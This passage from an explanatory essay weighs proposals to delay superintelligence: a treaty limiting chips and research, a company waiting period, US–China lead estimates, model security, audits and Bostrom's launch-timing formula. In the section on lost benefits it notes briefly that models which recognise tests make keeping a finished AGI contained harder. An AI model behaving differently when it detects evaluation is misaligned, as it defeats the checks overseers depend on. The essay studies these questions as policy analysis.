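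Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, they think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could reveal most violations. Countries would respond to violations first with sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the project.

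The halt could last decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and broadly agreed on which methods work. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for such a treaty and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They also concede that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, because it centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers, but they argue that the present race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

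Letting countries keep their chips makes the treaty easier to accept but also easier to break. A country that withdrew could start a large training run almost at once, whereas without chips it might need a decade to build the factories and data centres. The treaty is designed to keep the benefits of existing AI, and it relies on other countries to intervene in time.

### Rivals and China

A company that slows down alone may simply let a competitor take the lead. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security, but that since 2025 its rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Amodei will not impose the longer waiting period on Anthropic unless competitors accept it too. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others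 do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a position Scott Alexander opposes.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months. It argues that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not train on American models' outputs, copy proven techniques or steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too.

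The effect depends on whether American companies delay releasing their models or limit the computing power they use. If they kept new models private for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might not shrink. But American companies would keep improving their models in private, so superintelligence would arrive no later. Limiting computing power would slow them down, but they would lose part of their lead, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would lose all of it.

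By these figures, a 60-day waiting period fits within the lead, since it delays superintelligence by about four months. An extra year or two probably doesn't fit, and Plan A's ten years certainly don't. Scher and colleagues likewise estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries.

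In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead will seem large enough. People she met in Washington wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down, but nobody could say how far. Pursuing that lead by automating AI research faster would use up the time the slowdown was supposed to provide.

### Stolen models

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the finished model. A waiting period makes theft a bigger problem in one respect, because the company holds its newest model on its servers for two months, while a thief could use it immediately.

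Anthropic said a main reason for delaying pretraining was to protect its models better. It now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it is replacing outside software with its own where it can. These measures take time, which is an argument for a short delay even if alignment research gained nothing from it.

The international proposals create different security problems. Plan A makes research public, which removes the reason to steal it but also the leader's advantage. The draft treaty lets foreign inspectors into data centres, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

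### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. The company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October, weeks before its shares began trading, and kept releasing new products all autumn. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

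Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic promised them employee-like access and OpenAI then did the same, but Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows how much protecting those secrets can limit what the public learns.

Compulsory rules would help only if they were effectively enforced. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but expects a company could game the audits. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 alongside the policy it actually uses. This is partly why the more ambitious proposals rely on limits on chips instead.

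### Lost benefits

Bostrom makes the most careful case against a long delay, counting only the interests of people alive now. If the chance of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed proportion each year, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the present risk, *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. It produces the following waits.

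| Yearly fall in risk | Present risk 20% | Present risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once |
| 5% | launch at once | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it improves very quickly, the safety work is soon done and a long wait is unnecessary.

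Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice depends on how much safety research speeds up once researchers have a real system to test. He expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

Scher and colleagues want governments to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and by then more chips will have spread around the world. Bostrom's strategy works if a company can keep a finished AGI secure, contained and unused while testing it. Security failures, competition and models that recognise tests all make that harder.

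Each proposal can be judged by comparing the deaths during the delay with the reduction in extinction risk. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people, or 0.27% of those alive, would die during Gould and Bostock's 126 days. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, the delay would save more living people than died during it if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.27 percentage points. A ten-year delay, as in Plan A, would need to cut the risk by almost eight points, and a 30-year halt by about 23. According to ITmedia, Plan A puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% to 30%, so even at 10%, a ten-year delay could be worthwhile for people alive now if it removed most of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk is reason enough for their treaty. By this calculation, a 10% risk would not justify a 30-year halt for people alive now, but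 it would if future generations were counted too.

These thresholds are probably too high, because existing AI would stay in use during a pause and new medicines would take years to reach people anyway. Plan A gives up even less, since in its scenario AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 and the economy roughly doubles each year.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. One that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again, and an exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap forward when it ended. The draft treaty addresses this last risk by restricting research and chips, but he thinks a tightly enforced global ban like this is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He is least worried about a leading company using its lead to pause for safety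 work, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. Anthropic's measures resemble this, but he notes that leads now last only a few months.

### What governments have done

As of early December 2026, Amodei's waiting period was still a proposal to Congress, and neither Plan A nor the draft treaty had become the basis for negotiations between the United States and China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for pacing, but the American and Chinese governments, which would matter most, rejected it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China has still shown interest in some forms of cooperation. Semafor reported that China's top diplomat said around mid-2026 that Beijing was speeding up plans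 for a global AI cooperation organisation.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. Disclosure and independent checks could help countries verify a later slowdown. However, the compact would not by itself delay superintelligence, because its announced aims include no waiting period or limit on computing power.
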